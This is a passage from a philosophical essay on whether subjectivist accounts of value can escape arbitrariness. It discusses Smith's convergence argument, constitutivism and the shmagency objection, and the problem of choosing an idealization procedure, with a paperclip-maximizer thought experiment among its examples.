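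Smith allows that rational agents may like different drinks. He prefers beer to wine, and he admits that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit the local wine bar and he doesn't. But he counts a person's preferences among her circumstances, so rational agents could still all want the same thing, which is to go to the wine bar if they prefer wine and to the pub if they prefer beer. Sobel considers this a virtue of the theory, because accounting for matters of taste had been one of the clearest advantages of the views Smith opposes.

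The device works only for preferences that people are prepared to treat as tastes. Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel. Gibbard calls this second kind of attitude an ideal. Sobel points out that Smith is right only if rational agents agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the same ideals.

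For all idealized agents to agree, they would have to agree about much more than morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they someday stop caring how they look, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste. Someone can have an ideal like this without thinking that people who lack it are immoral or irrational. On becoming fully rational, people would have to either give up all such optional ideals or realize that they were wrong to think them optional.

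Strandberg raises a different difficulty, using Smith's example. A man has lost a humiliating game of squash and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly shake hands. But his fully rational self would advise his actual self to leave the court, because he may swing the racket if he gets close. Smith thinks reasons come from this sort of advice. Strandberg objects that the advice depends on the man's actual desires, so two people in the same situation could have different reasons even if all fully rational advisers agreed.

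Smith can reply that the man's urge is one of his circumstances, just as a sprained ankle would be. Strandberg finds this reply forced, but realists say something similar when they advise the jazz lover to go to the jazz club. Smith's argument requires only that the advisers' own standards don't vary with the desires they started with.

### Must reasons be the same for everyone?

Sobel considers two things Smith might mean by saying that arbitrariness undermines normative significance. He might mean that people can't take their desires seriously once they realize they could rationally have lacked them. This is false, since followers of Hume believe they could rationally have lacked their desires and still act on them. Or he might mean that nothing justifies treating such desires as a source of reasons, but this is what the two sides disagree about. Sobel could be fully rational without preferring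 chocolate ice cream, yet his preference seems to give him a reason to choose it. He asks what would be incoherent about all his reasons being like that.

Smith's complaint has more force against a subjectivist who thinks that idealization *justifies* the attitudes that survive it. An appeal court might correct factual mistakes in the record and then uphold whatever verdict the jury reached. If it upheld a conviction, that would be no sign that the defendant was guilty, because it would have upheld an acquittal too. Similarly, a desire gains no support from surviving idealization if the opposite desire would also have survived in someone who began with it. But subjectivists who idealize for Sobel's reason, to make sure that the agent wants the thing as it actually is, don't claim that surviving idealization supports a desire.

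Smith also argued that when two people dispute whether there is a reason to do something, they seem to be discussing the same question. If reasons were relative, he thought, each would use "reason" to mean "reason for me", and they would be talking past each other. Sobel replies that they may be talking about the same person's reasons. If two friends argue about whether Anna has a reason to leave Swansea, a subjectivist can say that they disagree about what Anna would want if she deliberated well. At most one of them is right, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Sobel concedes that subjectivists probably can't make sense of reasons that apply to all rational agents as such, but it doesn't follow that they must give up reasons altogether.

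The consequences of Smith's requirement are also hard to believe. If rational agents wouldn't converge, nobody has a reason to avoid pain, or to choose a flavour of ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her. Sobel suggests that Smith could retreat to the weaker claim that a person has a particular reason if all rational agents would converge on the relevant desire, even if they differed about other things.

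The weaker claim is an improvement, but it gives every possible rational agent a veto over everyone's reasons. Suppose an ascetic could be fully rational and still want himself to eat plain food, whatever he liked. He would not share the desire to have chocolate if one likes chocolate. The weaker claim would then imply that no chocolate lover has a reason to choose chocolate, even if no such ascetic ever exists.

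### Many coherent sets of desires

Hubin doubts that deliberation would lead radically different agents to agree. He allows that correcting beliefs can do more than critics of Hume suppose. A man who learns that his love of dangerous sports frightens his family may try to rid himself of it, even though he loves the sports for their own sake. But the discovery moves him only because he also cares about his family. If one person wants others to flourish and another wants them to suffer, each for its own sake, Hubin sees no reason to expect that facts and careful thought would reconcile them. Gibbard's Caligula seems to be someone whose desires would survive both.

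It is also unclear why a rational agent must make her desires systematic. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make these desires more systematic by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but he can't see what mistake this would correct. Hills makes a similar point about someone who happens to like greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for its own sake. This person might come to like dogs in general, but reason doesn't require it.

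Smith might answer that these are tastes, and that incoherence is a fault only in a person's values. This is plausible, but he can't easily use it, because he defines the valuable as what people would desire once they had made their desires coherent. He therefore can't rely on a prior idea of value to explain why they should make them coherent.

Even if reason requires a unified set of desires, it may not require any particular one. Hubin compares desires to observations, since many theories can fit the same observations. He calls one set of desires an "admissible successor" of another if an agent could move from the old set to the new one by correcting her beliefs and deliberating as Smith describes, without rational error. According to his underdetermination thesis, at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors.

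For example, a woman might want to keep her promises and to help people. She could bring these desires together by treating promises as a way of helping, since people benefit from being able to rely on one another. Or she could treat helping as something people owe each other, much as they owe what they have promised. Suppose she once promised a dying man to visit his grave every year, and nobody else knows. If she keeps promises only to help people, she may no longer want to go. If she thinks of helping and promising as debts, she will still want to go. Each outlook is coherent, so she can't choose between them on grounds of coherence. She could prefer the one that preserves more of what she wanted before, but then her choice would depend on the desires she started with.

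Deliberation could even increase people's disagreements. Hubin imagines wanting a slightly more steeply graduated income tax than someone else does. As the two of them learn the facts and look for general desires behind their opinions, one may become a radical egalitarian and the other a believer in laissez-faire.

### What moral argument has achieved

Smith's case for optimism was empirical. He observed that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can establish. He made three points about the disagreements that remain. First, people already agree about a great deal, as they show by sharing words like "courageous" and "brutal", which describe and evaluate at once. Second, moral argument helped end earlier disputes that seemed just as entrenched, such as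 those about slavery and women's rights. Third, where people are still deadlocked, we can often point to a failure of reasoning on one side.

Sobel replies that many of the arguments that produced agreement were bad. Some contained mistakes of fact or logic, and others were addressed to people who couldn't object or who had grown up with the same moral education. A shared moral vocabulary shows that people already agree, and argument can help them notice this, but that doesn't show that argument could create agreement between people who began with very different views. Smith also endorsed Parfit's remark that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. Sobel thinks this weakens the historical case. If informed deliberators wouldn't rely on religious authority, the many past agreements that did rely on it are poor evidence of what such deliberators would conclude.

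Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes other ways people come to agree without good arguments. In an experiment that M. A. Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements drew closer together when they had to describe what they saw to a group. People may also adopt a common morality because it is useful to have one, as a football team settles on a shirt colour. Rulers have also often taxed or threatened dissenters until they conformed.

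Michael Huemer, whom Hassan discusses, thinks that such explanations leave too much to coincidence. Over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and torture and towards democracy, and fear of standing out doesn't explain why they all moved in the same direction. One answer, which Hassan takes from Shaun Nichols, is that norms are more likely to survive if they fit the emotions people already have. Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of explanations like this defeats Smith's argument. That is too strong, because an explanation can be the best one even when others are possible. But if Nichols is even partly right, the trend is weak evidence about agents in general, since other agents may lack the emotions that helped produce it.

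According to Sobel, history would support Smith's view if people from radically different cultures had repeatedly come to agree because of facts and logic. But even these cases would involve only humans, who presumably differ less from one another than they do from Clippy.

### Why agents might agree

Let *s* be an agent's starting attitudes, and let *I(s)* be the attitudes that the agent would have after idealization. Convergence is then the claim that

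*I(s)* = *I(t)*, for all possible starting attitudes *s* and *t*.

The attitudes in *I(s)* can be conditional, like the desire to go to the wine bar if one prefers wine. If Hubin's underdetermination thesis is true, *I(s)* may not pick out a single set of attitudes, and one person's idealized selves can disagree. Convergence would then require every *s* to have exactly one admissible successor, the same one for every *s*.

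Lillehammer points out that Smith's rational process is the same for all agents and includes learning all the relevant facts. So if two agents finish with different desires, either they began with different ones or they took different steps where reason permitted either. Convergence implies that neither difference ever affects agents' final desires.

But a procedure can satisfy the formula without giving anyone a reason. It could erase whatever attitudes an agent has and install a love of paperclips. *I(s)* would then be the same for every *s*, yet nobody would conclude that we all have a reason to make paperclips. Everyone would have converged on staples if the designers had preferred them. A theorist who stipulates that no agent is rational without a desire to reduce suffering does something similar, though she chooses a better value. Hubin calls this "too easy to be worth doing", and he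 credits Smith with avoiding it.

It matters why the agents agree. Suppose the procedure only supplies facts and removes incoherence, without favouring any particular end, and still leads every agent to the same attitudes. The agents might agree because there are independent values for them to find, because they all share something that determines the result, or by luck.

If idealized agents agree because they have all discovered independent values, realism is true. Smith can't explain their agreement this way, though his talk of unobvious moral truths can suggest that he does. On his theory, a moral claim is true partly because fully rational agents would converge, so its truth can't also explain why they converge.

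Suppose instead that every possible *s* includes some common element *c*, and that *I(s)* depends only on *c*. Value would then still come from agents' attitudes, but only from attitudes that no agent could lack. Smith wrote in 1994 that "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires", which suggests that the common element is the ability to reason. His critics couldn't see how that ability would produce any particular desire. Smith decided in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024) that his 1994 account of how to criticize such desires was wrong, and he has looked for a better answer in the nature of agency. Such an explanation would remove the contingency, but an attitude that every agent must have could still be unjustified.

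Luck could explain agreement among the agents who actually exist. Perhaps they all happen to descend from social animals, and nobody ever builds Clippy. But somebody could have built Clippy, so this agreement would be as contingent as the attitudes that produced it. Agreement among all *possible* agents would be necessary, and calling it luck would only mean that nothing explains it. That would not tell someone much about why her values have any authority.

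### Agreement among humans

Convergence is more plausible if *s* ranges only over the attitudes that human beings start with. Hubin is pessimistic even about this, but he describes two ways it could happen. Human nature may give people similar desires to begin with. Or, as Gibbard has suggested, people may tend to reach a consensus with those around them, in which case they might have good reason to agree without having good reason to agree on any particular thing.

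Convergence among idealized humans would be worth having. A woman might fear that she would have had quite different values if she had grown up elsewhere. If humans would converge, she could reply that enough information and reflection would have led her to the same values anyway, so her reasons do not depend on her upbringing.

But it is hard to say which humans have to agree. If only those now alive count, then, as Sobel remarks, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. So the claim has to cover people who might have existed, and we then have to say how different from us someone could be and still count. A child might be born with no capacity for sympathy and never come to care about others, however much she reflected. If she counts, humans probably don't converge. If we exclude her because she wouldn't agree with us, we have guaranteed agreement by definition again.

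Even if all possible humans would converge on the same values, other intelligent creatures might have evolved instead of humans. If they had been more like Street's lions, the same process of deliberation would presumably have led them to other values. Smith's premise that nothing arbitrary can give anyone a reason also applies to facts about a species, so anyone who accepts it should find human nature as poor a foundation for value as one person's desires. Subjectivists who reject the premise don't need convergence to answer the arbitrariness objection.

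## Value grounded in what every agent must be

In 1994 Smith hoped that good reasoning would lead all agents to the same desires, whatever they began with. He now looks instead for desires that an agent needs in order to be a good agent. If there are such desires, a subjectivist could ground value in them without appealing to anything an agent merely happens to want. Clippy's programmers could have made it want staples instead, but any agent they built would need to have whatever makes something an agent.

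Constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent because following them, or being committed to them, is part of being an agent. They often compare acting to playing chess. If a beginner asks why she should avoid being checkmated, we can tell her that someone who isn't trying to avoid it isn't playing chess. Constitutivists want an equally good answer for someone who asks why she should be moral or take the means to her ends.

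David Enoch, the view's best-known critic, describes another of its attractions in *Shmagency Revisited*, his chapter in *New Waves in Metaethics* (Brady 2011). Many philosophers agree with Williams that a person's reasons depend on her motives, so reasons seem to vary as motives do. But if every possible agent has certain motives, the reasons that depend on them apply to everyone.

### Korsgaard on humanity

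Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known Kantian version of the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with the human ability to step back from an impulse. A woman who wants to shout at her son can notice the desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to shout. While she is asking, the desire alone can't settle what she does. On Korsgaard's account, the woman settles it by appealing to a practical identity, a description under which she values herself. Her identity as a mother, for example, gives her a reason to keep her temper.

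Korsgaard accepts that identities like these are contingent. The woman might have had no children, and she could emigrate and stop thinking of herself as a citizen of the country she left. But she can't give up all her practical identities, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act. Her need for some identity doesn't come from being a mother or a citizen. It comes from being human, by which Korsgaard means being a reflective creature that can't act without reasons. The argument is roughly this:

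1. A reflective creature can't act without treating something as a reason.
2. To treat something as a reason, she must value herself under some practical identity.
3. Each particular identity is contingent, but she needs to have some identity because she is human.
4. So if she values anything at all, she is committed to valuing her own humanity.

In Korsgaard's words, "you must value your humanity if you are to act at all."

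The first three steps concern what a reflective creature needs. Only the fourth introduces a substantive value, and it is doubtful that this step follows from the others. A man can't enjoy his dinner without an appetite, but he can value the dinner without valuing his appetite. Korsgaard would say that humanity is different because it is the source of all the woman's reasons, so she can't take them seriously while thinking their source worthless. But a source of value needn't itself be valuable. A government's stamp can turn paper into a banknote even if nobody would pay for the stamp. Similarly, subjectivists think that a groundless liking for flannel can make flannel pyjamas worth buying, whether or not the liking is worth having. Korsgaard needs something close to the backing requirement, the claim that an attitude gives reasons only if there is a reason to hold it. She then offers humanity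 as what finally satisfies that requirement.

Even if the fourth step is sound, it shows only that the woman must value her own humanity. Korsgaard recognizes that she needs a further argument to show that anyone has obligations to other people. Caligula might take great pride in his ability to set his own ends and care nothing for the same ability in his victims. Valuing one's humanity also gives little guidance by itself. The soldier and the pacifist in Baker's example are equally human, and each could say that she honours her humanity by living up to the identity she has chosen.

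### Smith on ideal agents

In his 2024 paper, Smith explains why he gave up his earlier argument, which relied on moral debate to bring ideal reasoners to the same desires. He imagines two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could agree to. To decide which of them reasoned ideally, we would have to know whose premises deserved belief, and Smith couldn't determine that without assuming an answer to the moral question. In 1994 he had blamed such deadlocks on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to identify these faults without already knowing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

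His new argument assumes nothing about morality. It begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind whose nature sets a standard for ranking its members. A parasite gets its nourishment from a host at the host's expense, so one parasite is better than another, as a parasite, if it does this more successfully. Smith thinks agents are also a goodness-fixing kind. In *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025), he defines an agent as something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to realize its desires in it. An ideal agent has both capacities to the fullest degree and exercises them robustly, meaning it would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

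A follower of Hume can agree so far, because none of this specifies what an agent should want. Smith argues that robustness requires particular desires. A man's success in life at forty may depend on what he did at twenty. If he looked after his mind at twenty only because he happened not to like drinking, his present abilities are partly luck. To have them robustly, he must have wanted, for its own sake, to keep the capacities of an agent, and also wanted not to interfere with his later use of them. He needs self-control as well, in case these desires fail. Smith imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever he is about to act against his own judgement, and the pain brings him back into line with it.

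The man is also vulnerable to other people, who could deceive him, injure him or withhold the help he needed as a child. If they merely happen not to want to harm him, his success is again fragile. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that they all want every agent to have the capacities of agency and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. On his view, a person's reasons come from what her ideal counterpart would want her to do. Everyone therefore has a reason to help others have these capacities, a reason not to interfere with their use, and, beyond that, a reason to do whatever she wants. Smith counts the first two reasons as moral because they apply to everyone regardless of their other desires. Only fairly sophisticated agents have such reasons, but the reasons protect all agents, including infants and many animals.

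These reasons are vague, and they can conflict. In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Davis (2016) says people have told him that he would understand the world better if he learned econometrics, but he strongly wants not to spend his summers on it. Making him learn it would improve his capacity to understand the world by interfering with his capacity to do what he wants. Davis argues that not interfering usually matters more. Smith suggests weighing the reasons by asking which option comes closest to how things would be if all agents were ideal, and he expects that people will need social rules to settle much of the rest.

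### From oneself to others

The most questionable step is from the agent's own capacities to everyone else's. The man of forty needs other people to want not to interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that he must want not to interfere with them. Smith fills this gap by holding that an agent is open to criticism if he lacks a desire that other agents need him to have. But this brings in a moral value, because it counts him as a defective agent for what he might do to somebody else. Someone who has agreed only that agents are better for knowing the world and getting what they want has no reason yet to accept that value.

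Smith defends the step by comparing two conceptions of an ideal agent. If agents can have any desires at all, an ideal agent is safe only if the others happen to want compatible things, he can dominate them, or they can't reach him. Slightly different circumstances would leave him exposed. He is safer on the second conception, where all the others want not to interfere and have the self-control to restrain themselves when that desire fails. Smith thinks we should prefer the conception on which ideal agents are more secure.

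However, a tyrant who lacked the desire not to interfere would be just as secure among such agents, as long as the others kept theirs. Smith can reply that the tyrant isn't ideal, and so the others aren't living among ideal agents. But that reply assumes that an ideal agent needs the desire, which is the question at issue. The comparison gives the tyrant a reason to hope that his neighbours are considerate, and perhaps to pretend that he is too.

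Davis sets out an earlier version of Smith's argument, which starts from a conflict between the two capacities. Suppose a man wants to believe that his business is thriving, whatever the accounts show. If he is good at getting what he wants, he will believe it even when it is false, which makes him worse at knowing the world. Smith removed the conflict by giving the ideal agent a stronger desire not to interfere with his own ability to form beliefs. Smith then argued that an agent who had this concern for himself but not for others would be making an "arbitrary distinction", since he relies on others as well as himself, and all of them have the same interest in being left alone.

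This is the charge Parfit made against the man who cares only about people within a mile, that he draws a line where there is no relevant difference. It has some appeal here too, but a man's future is his in a way that a stranger's isn't, and egoists think this difference matters a great deal. So an argument meant to show that morality isn't arbitrary relies on a prior judgement about which distinctions are arbitrary. Davis also suggests that agents who care about everyone's capacities have more secure capacities themselves than agents who care only about people nearby, because anyone might one day be able to affect them. This explains why it is safer to live among people with wide concerns, but it doesn't show that the tyrant is any worse off.

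Smith also now says he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary. A person's reasons to take up sailing or live by the sea still depend on what she happens to want, and another ideal agent might want something else. Such reasons are arbitrary in exactly the sense that worried him in 1994, but he now thinks this is not a problem, because it leaves people free to decide how to live.

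This is a large concession, because Smith's 1994 argument needed the premise that nothing arbitrary can give anyone a reason, and he no longer accepts it. He still thinks that moral reasons must be the same for everyone, but that claim is only about morality, so it doesn't support a realist who objects that contingent attitudes are too arbitrary to make *anything* valuable.

### Agents and shmagents

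Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that agents have some constitutive aim, and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a shmagent, which lacks whatever is constitutive of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If we tell the shmagent that it won't count as an agent, and its movements won't count as actions, unless it adopts a certain aim, it can ask why that should matter to it.

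Clippy could say the same. If Korsgaard is right that an agent must value its own humanity, or some equivalent, then Clippy may not be an agent. But it can still make paperclips, and it loses nothing it cares about. On Smith's view, Clippy is an agent, but a poor one if it doesn't mind interfering with others. This need not trouble Clippy, just as most people aren't troubled by being bad at things they don't care to do.

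According to Enoch, the norms that constitute agency may be "just as arbitrary as other features (such as desires)" that we find in ourselves. They would matter if we had an independent reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess matter to someone with a reason to play. But that reason wouldn't come from the nature of agency, so constitutivism wouldn't be a complete account of where reasons come from.

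The usual reply is that agency is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing, but nobody can stop being an agent in order to consider whether to be one. Luca Ferrero argues that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, and weighs the answers, is already exercising agency. Someone who sincerely asks the question has therefore accepted the standards she is asking about.

Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, illustrates his point with an invented game of stealing food from children, which has its own rules and standards of success. Being unable to stop playing wouldn't give her a reason to steal the food. Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter who asks the question. Suppose a philosopher writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy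 papers. What she is doing is in some way incoherent, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers still ought to stop.

Enoch is right that inescapability isn't authority. An aim can be unjustified even if no agent could help having it.

A constitutivist could reply that agents already care about the aim. David Velleman holds that whenever people act, they are partly moved by a desire to understand what they are doing. On his view, they are like a chess player who wants to win, and such a player much more plausibly has a reason to look for checkmate than someone who finds herself at the board with no interest in the game.

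But it is more plausible because she wants to win, and that desire is contingent. If wanting something is enough to give a person a reason, her contingent desires give her reasons too, and the inescapable desire is special only in that everyone has it. On this reading, constitutivism depends on ordinary subjectivism, so it can't be used to defend it. If only inescapable desires give reasons, constitutivists still have to explain why.

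### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Some recent defenders think the objection rests on an unreasonable demand. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection's force. He thinks it makes no sense to say that a creature incapable of choice has reasons to choose agency. Agents can sensibly ask whether to remain agents, for example when considering whether to give up their lives for others. But Silverstein thinks the standards of agency determine the answer, and that it may sometimes be no.

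Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, replies that defenders have ignored shmagents who are outside agency and considering whether to enter it. He concludes that nobody has yet answered the objection. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, thinks the objection's success depends on the type of norm. It does not apply at all to norms of belief, in her view, and it loses much of its force, though not all, against constitutivism about morality.

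Paakkunainen offers a simpler defence. She argues that constitutivists don't need to give shmagents a reason to be agents, even if shmagents can intelligibly ask for one. The arrangement of a ball's particles explains why the ball is spherical, although the particles needn't be spherical. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why agents have reasons to do various things, even if there is no further reason to be an agent. Constitutivists do have to explain how the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of chess and of the stealing game don't, but their theory was already meant to explain this.

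This seems right, and it means that Enoch can't refute constitutivism just by asking for a reason to be an agent. But ordinary subjectivists can use the same defence. If the nature of agency can ground reasons when there is no reason to be an agent, it is hard to see why Albert's love of Bach can't ground a reason to turn on the radio when there is no reason to love Bach. Albert's love is contingent and agency isn't, at least for agents, but Paakkunainen's argument doesn't depend on that difference. So constitutivists who answer Enoch this way can't also object that subjectivists appeal to attitudes that no reasons support.

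### Too thin, or contingent again

Street, who accepts that people's values are contingent, agrees that one doesn't need a reason to be an agent. Her objection to the Kantian argument is instead that what all agents share is too thin to yield moral conclusions. She thinks certain formal norms come with valuing anything. For example, someone who wants to be in Leeds tonight and knows that only the last train will get her there makes a mistake if she stays at home while still wanting to go. Caligula can satisfy norms like this perfectly. To derive a reason for him to stop torturing people, a Kantian would have to add something richer, such as sympathy or respect for others. But an agent could lack these, so they too are contingent.

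Street raises a related dilemma for Korsgaard's claim that an agent must value her own humanity. The claim might mean that every agent has a reason to value it, whatever else she values. Street thinks this would be a normative truth independent of anyone's attitudes, which would make Korsgaard a realist. Or the claim might only be about what counts as an agent, just as someone must have children to count as a parent. A childless man isn't breaking a rule of parenthood. Similarly, something that values nothing at all isn't an agent, but it isn't ignoring a reason it has.

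A Kantian can try to avoid both options by using the instrumental norm that Street accepts. Alan Gewirth argued along these lines in 1978. If a person has an end, she has a reason to take the necessary means to it. Most means are necessary only for particular ends, but some are necessary for pursuing any end. A person must be alive to play chess, start a family or study philosophy, and even someone who intends to kill herself must stay alive until she has done it. So every agent seems to have a reason to stay alive, whatever she wants. This is a reason, not merely a definition, and it doesn't presuppose any value independent of agents.

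The argument shows that there are possibilities beyond Street's two readings, but it establishes only a limited reason to preserve one's own life. Caligula has this reason because he must stay alive to go on torturing people, but it doesn't require him to keep his victims alive. The reason may also be very weak. If a man's strongest desire is to save his daughter from a fire, staying alive matters to that desire only until she is safe. Everybody may have some reason to preserve their own life, but what they care about determines how strong it is and when other reasons outweigh it.

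Smith's argument is a more ambitious response to the dilemma. He can agree that an agent might lack any concern for others and still hold that an *ideal* agent couldn't. But his argument introduces concern for others at the step the tyrant can refuse. Without that step, it establishes only that an agent wants to protect his own capacities, which is about as much as Gewirth's reasoning establishes.

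### Why agency?

Each of us is an agent, but also a mammal, an organism and a carbon-based object. Nobody thinks we should decide what to do by the standards for being a good mammal. Constitutivists therefore face the selection problem of explaining why agency should be the one thing about us that matters. Pointing out that we can't stop being agents doesn't solve this problem, since we can't stop being mammals either.

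They also can't solve it by saying that only agency comes with a standard. If parasites are better or worse at living off their hosts, organisms are presumably better or worse at surviving and reproducing. By that standard a woman who doesn't want children may be an unsuccessful organism, but this gives her no reason to have any.

The best answer is that the question of what to do arises only for agents. An oak is an organism, but it can't ask what to do. When the woman considers whether to have a child, she can take into account the fact that she is a mammal, but she exercises her agency in considering the question at all. That is a good reason to expect an account of reasons to mention agency. It is less clear that it gives the standards of agency any authority. Asking the way to the station requires using some language, but the grammar of that language doesn't determine where the station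 is.

There may also be more than one thing to select within agency itself. Enoch imagines a variant of chess, called chess*, in which a player wins only if she gives checkmate in an even number of moves. Early in the game, someone playing chess is also making legal moves in chess*. She may have a reason to win at chess but seems to have none to win at chess*. Enoch asks "what's so special about agency?" if merely engaging in an activity doesn't give people reasons to achieve its aim.

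Constitutivists describe the aim of agency in different ways. Korsgaard thinks that people act in order to constitute themselves as unified agents, Velleman that they aim to understand themselves, and Smith that an agent's function is to know the world and realize its desires. Much of what people do seems to fit all three descriptions. But suppose a cautious accountant strongly wants to join a circus. She may do better by Smith's standard if she goes, and by Velleman's if she stays in a life that makes sense to her. A theory of agency might show that two of the three descriptions are wrong. If more than one is right, the fact that she can't escape these activities won't help her decide which standard should guide her.

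### If only thin norms survive

Even if constitutivists can derive only one norm from agency, that of taking the means to one's ends, it would still be useful to a subjectivist. Every agent could then make mistakes by a standard that applies to it simply because it is an agent. We could say, without appealing to our own values, that Clippy is going wrong as an agent when it pulls the wrong lever, and so is Williams's thirsty man when he is about to drink petrol. Correcting such mistakes is the most modest kind of idealization, and it would then have a non-contingent basis.

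It would also give agents with very different values something to discuss. A critic could show Caligula that one of his plans will fail, or that he can't achieve two of his aims together. She might even persuade him to leave some people alone, if hurting them would keep him from getting something he wanted more. But this would be advice about how to get what he wants, and it would change with his circumstances.

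The instrumental norm doesn't favour any end over another, so appealing to it doesn't answer the complaint that the ends themselves are arbitrary. On one common interpretation, it requires an agent only to take the means to her end or give up the end. A woman who wants to be a champion boxer but can't bear to train can comply by giving up boxing. Whether she has more reason to train or to give up boxing depends on what else she cares about, and if she cared about nothing, the norm would give her no reason to do anything.

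## Which idealized self counts?

Whether the reluctant boxer should train or give up boxing depends on what else she cares about, which may be hard to say. Clippy doesn't raise this difficulty, because its goal stays the same however much it learns. As Carlsmith points out, this means that idealization adds little in Clippy's case.

People have no slot like Clippy's. The boxer may long for a title, dread the gym, admire her disciplined sister and also find her dull, and believe on some days that all ambition is vanity. A friend of Carlsmith's described human attitudes as an "unholy and indeterminate brew". Idealizing subjectivists want to put these attitudes through a procedure whose output settles what the boxer values, as Clippy's slot does for Clippy. They can't require the procedure to leave her values unchanged, because on their theory her values are whatever the procedure produces.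 They also can't test it by whether it gives the right answer, as Enoch would test a watch, because there is no right answer until they have specified the procedure.

Yet some procedures shouldn't count. A skilful enough surgeon could rewire the boxer's brain to make her want only to eat bricks. Subjectivists who allow reading but not surgery need a reason for the distinction. Without one, their choice of procedure is arbitrary, which is worse than the original problem because the boxer's actual ambition was at least her own, even if it may have been an accident.

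### A novel that makes people selfish

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns, to his dismay, that it would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and he doesn't usually avoid books. If his idealized self has read everything, that self has read the novel and become an egoist. The man now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would think he had learned a better way to live. The subjectivist has to decide whether the idealization includes reading the novel before she can say what is valuable relative to him.

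The subjectivist might ask whether the method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If an orator can talk people into anything, the fact that he has talked them into egoism doesn't count in its favor. But ordinary attachments can fail this test. Anna's childhood would have attached her to Leeds as readily as to Swansea, and few people would call that brainwashing. The novel might even pass, since it may work only because of what it says. People usually distrust the orator because his success is a poor guide to the truth, but the subjectivist can't give that reason where there is no independent truth.

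### A brain the size of a galaxy

No human brain could hold all the facts, so a fully informed self would have to be a very strange creature. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and compares it to abstract jazz. Suppose Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He is drawn to the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

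Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced him, but it is doubtful that this gives Joe any reason to agree now. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could imagine enlarging the ant's mind until it knew everything, but so little of the resulting mind would come from the ant that it is hard to see why it should have any authority over what is valuable for ants. Similarly, a man deciding whether to put down his old dog wouldn't consult a godlike being that had once been a dog. Subjectivists who think an idealized human does have this authority over humans need to explain why the human case is different.

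Sobel's reply about butter pecan ice cream doesn't apply to galaxy Joe, who has in effect acquired new tastes. The woman who tries the ice cream discovers that it suits the tastes she already had.

### Letting the facts choose

Carlsmith considers three ways a subjectivist might choose a procedure. She could look for one that has authority regardless of the agent's attitudes, choose one based on the agent's actual attitudes, or choose one based on the agent's idealized attitudes.

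Full information is the best candidate for a procedure with authority of its own. One argument for it is that it prevents mistakes about means, but that doesn't help much when the agent's ends are still unsettled. A better argument is that, if there are no independent values, an agent with full information has nothing left to discover, and so no reason to put off a decision in the hope of learning more.

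The boxer might know everything about titles and gyms and still be as torn as before between ambition and comfort. Carlsmith thinks followers of Hume should have expected this, because if imperfect knowledge can't determine what people should want for its own sake, perfect knowledge can't either. Some people would also prefer not to know everything. If a man is determined to keep certain comforting illusions, a theory that requires full information overrides his wishes, and a subjectivist can't defend this by saying that the truth is worth having whatever he thinks.

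To reach a verdict, the theorist has to add more to the procedure. She might require the agent to be calm, but then she has to explain why calm responses count for more than angry ones. A realist can say that anger blinds people to what matters, but that assumes there is a truth about what matters for them to miss. The theorist might instead require a balance between judgements about cases and general principles, but then she has to decide how much weight to give to simple principles. We know that the balance used in physics works because we can check the results. If there is no independent truth about value, nobody can check results about value in the same way, so she would need another reason to copy that balance.

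Other theorists imagine many copies of the agent debating and voting in a parliament. The theorist has to choose the parliament's rules, and choosing between majority rule and a minority veto means deciding how much each of the agent's concerns matters. In all these cases, the theorist relies on her own values to specify a procedure that was meant to work without them.

### The order of two books

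Full information could leave the outcome open for another reason, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Two readers start with the same values, loyalty and fairness, each with a weight of 0.5. There are only two books to read, one praising each value. Each book shifts 0.2 of weight to the value it praises from the other, but only if the praised value has a weight of at least 0.5 when the reader opens the book. Otherwise, the reader finds the book unconvincing and the weights don't change.

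| Stage | Reader who starts with the loyalty book | Reader who starts with the fairness book |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Loyalty 0.5, fairness 0.5 | Loyalty 0.5, fairness 0.5 |
| After the first book | Loyalty 0.7, fairness 0.3 | Loyalty 0.3, fairness 0.7 |
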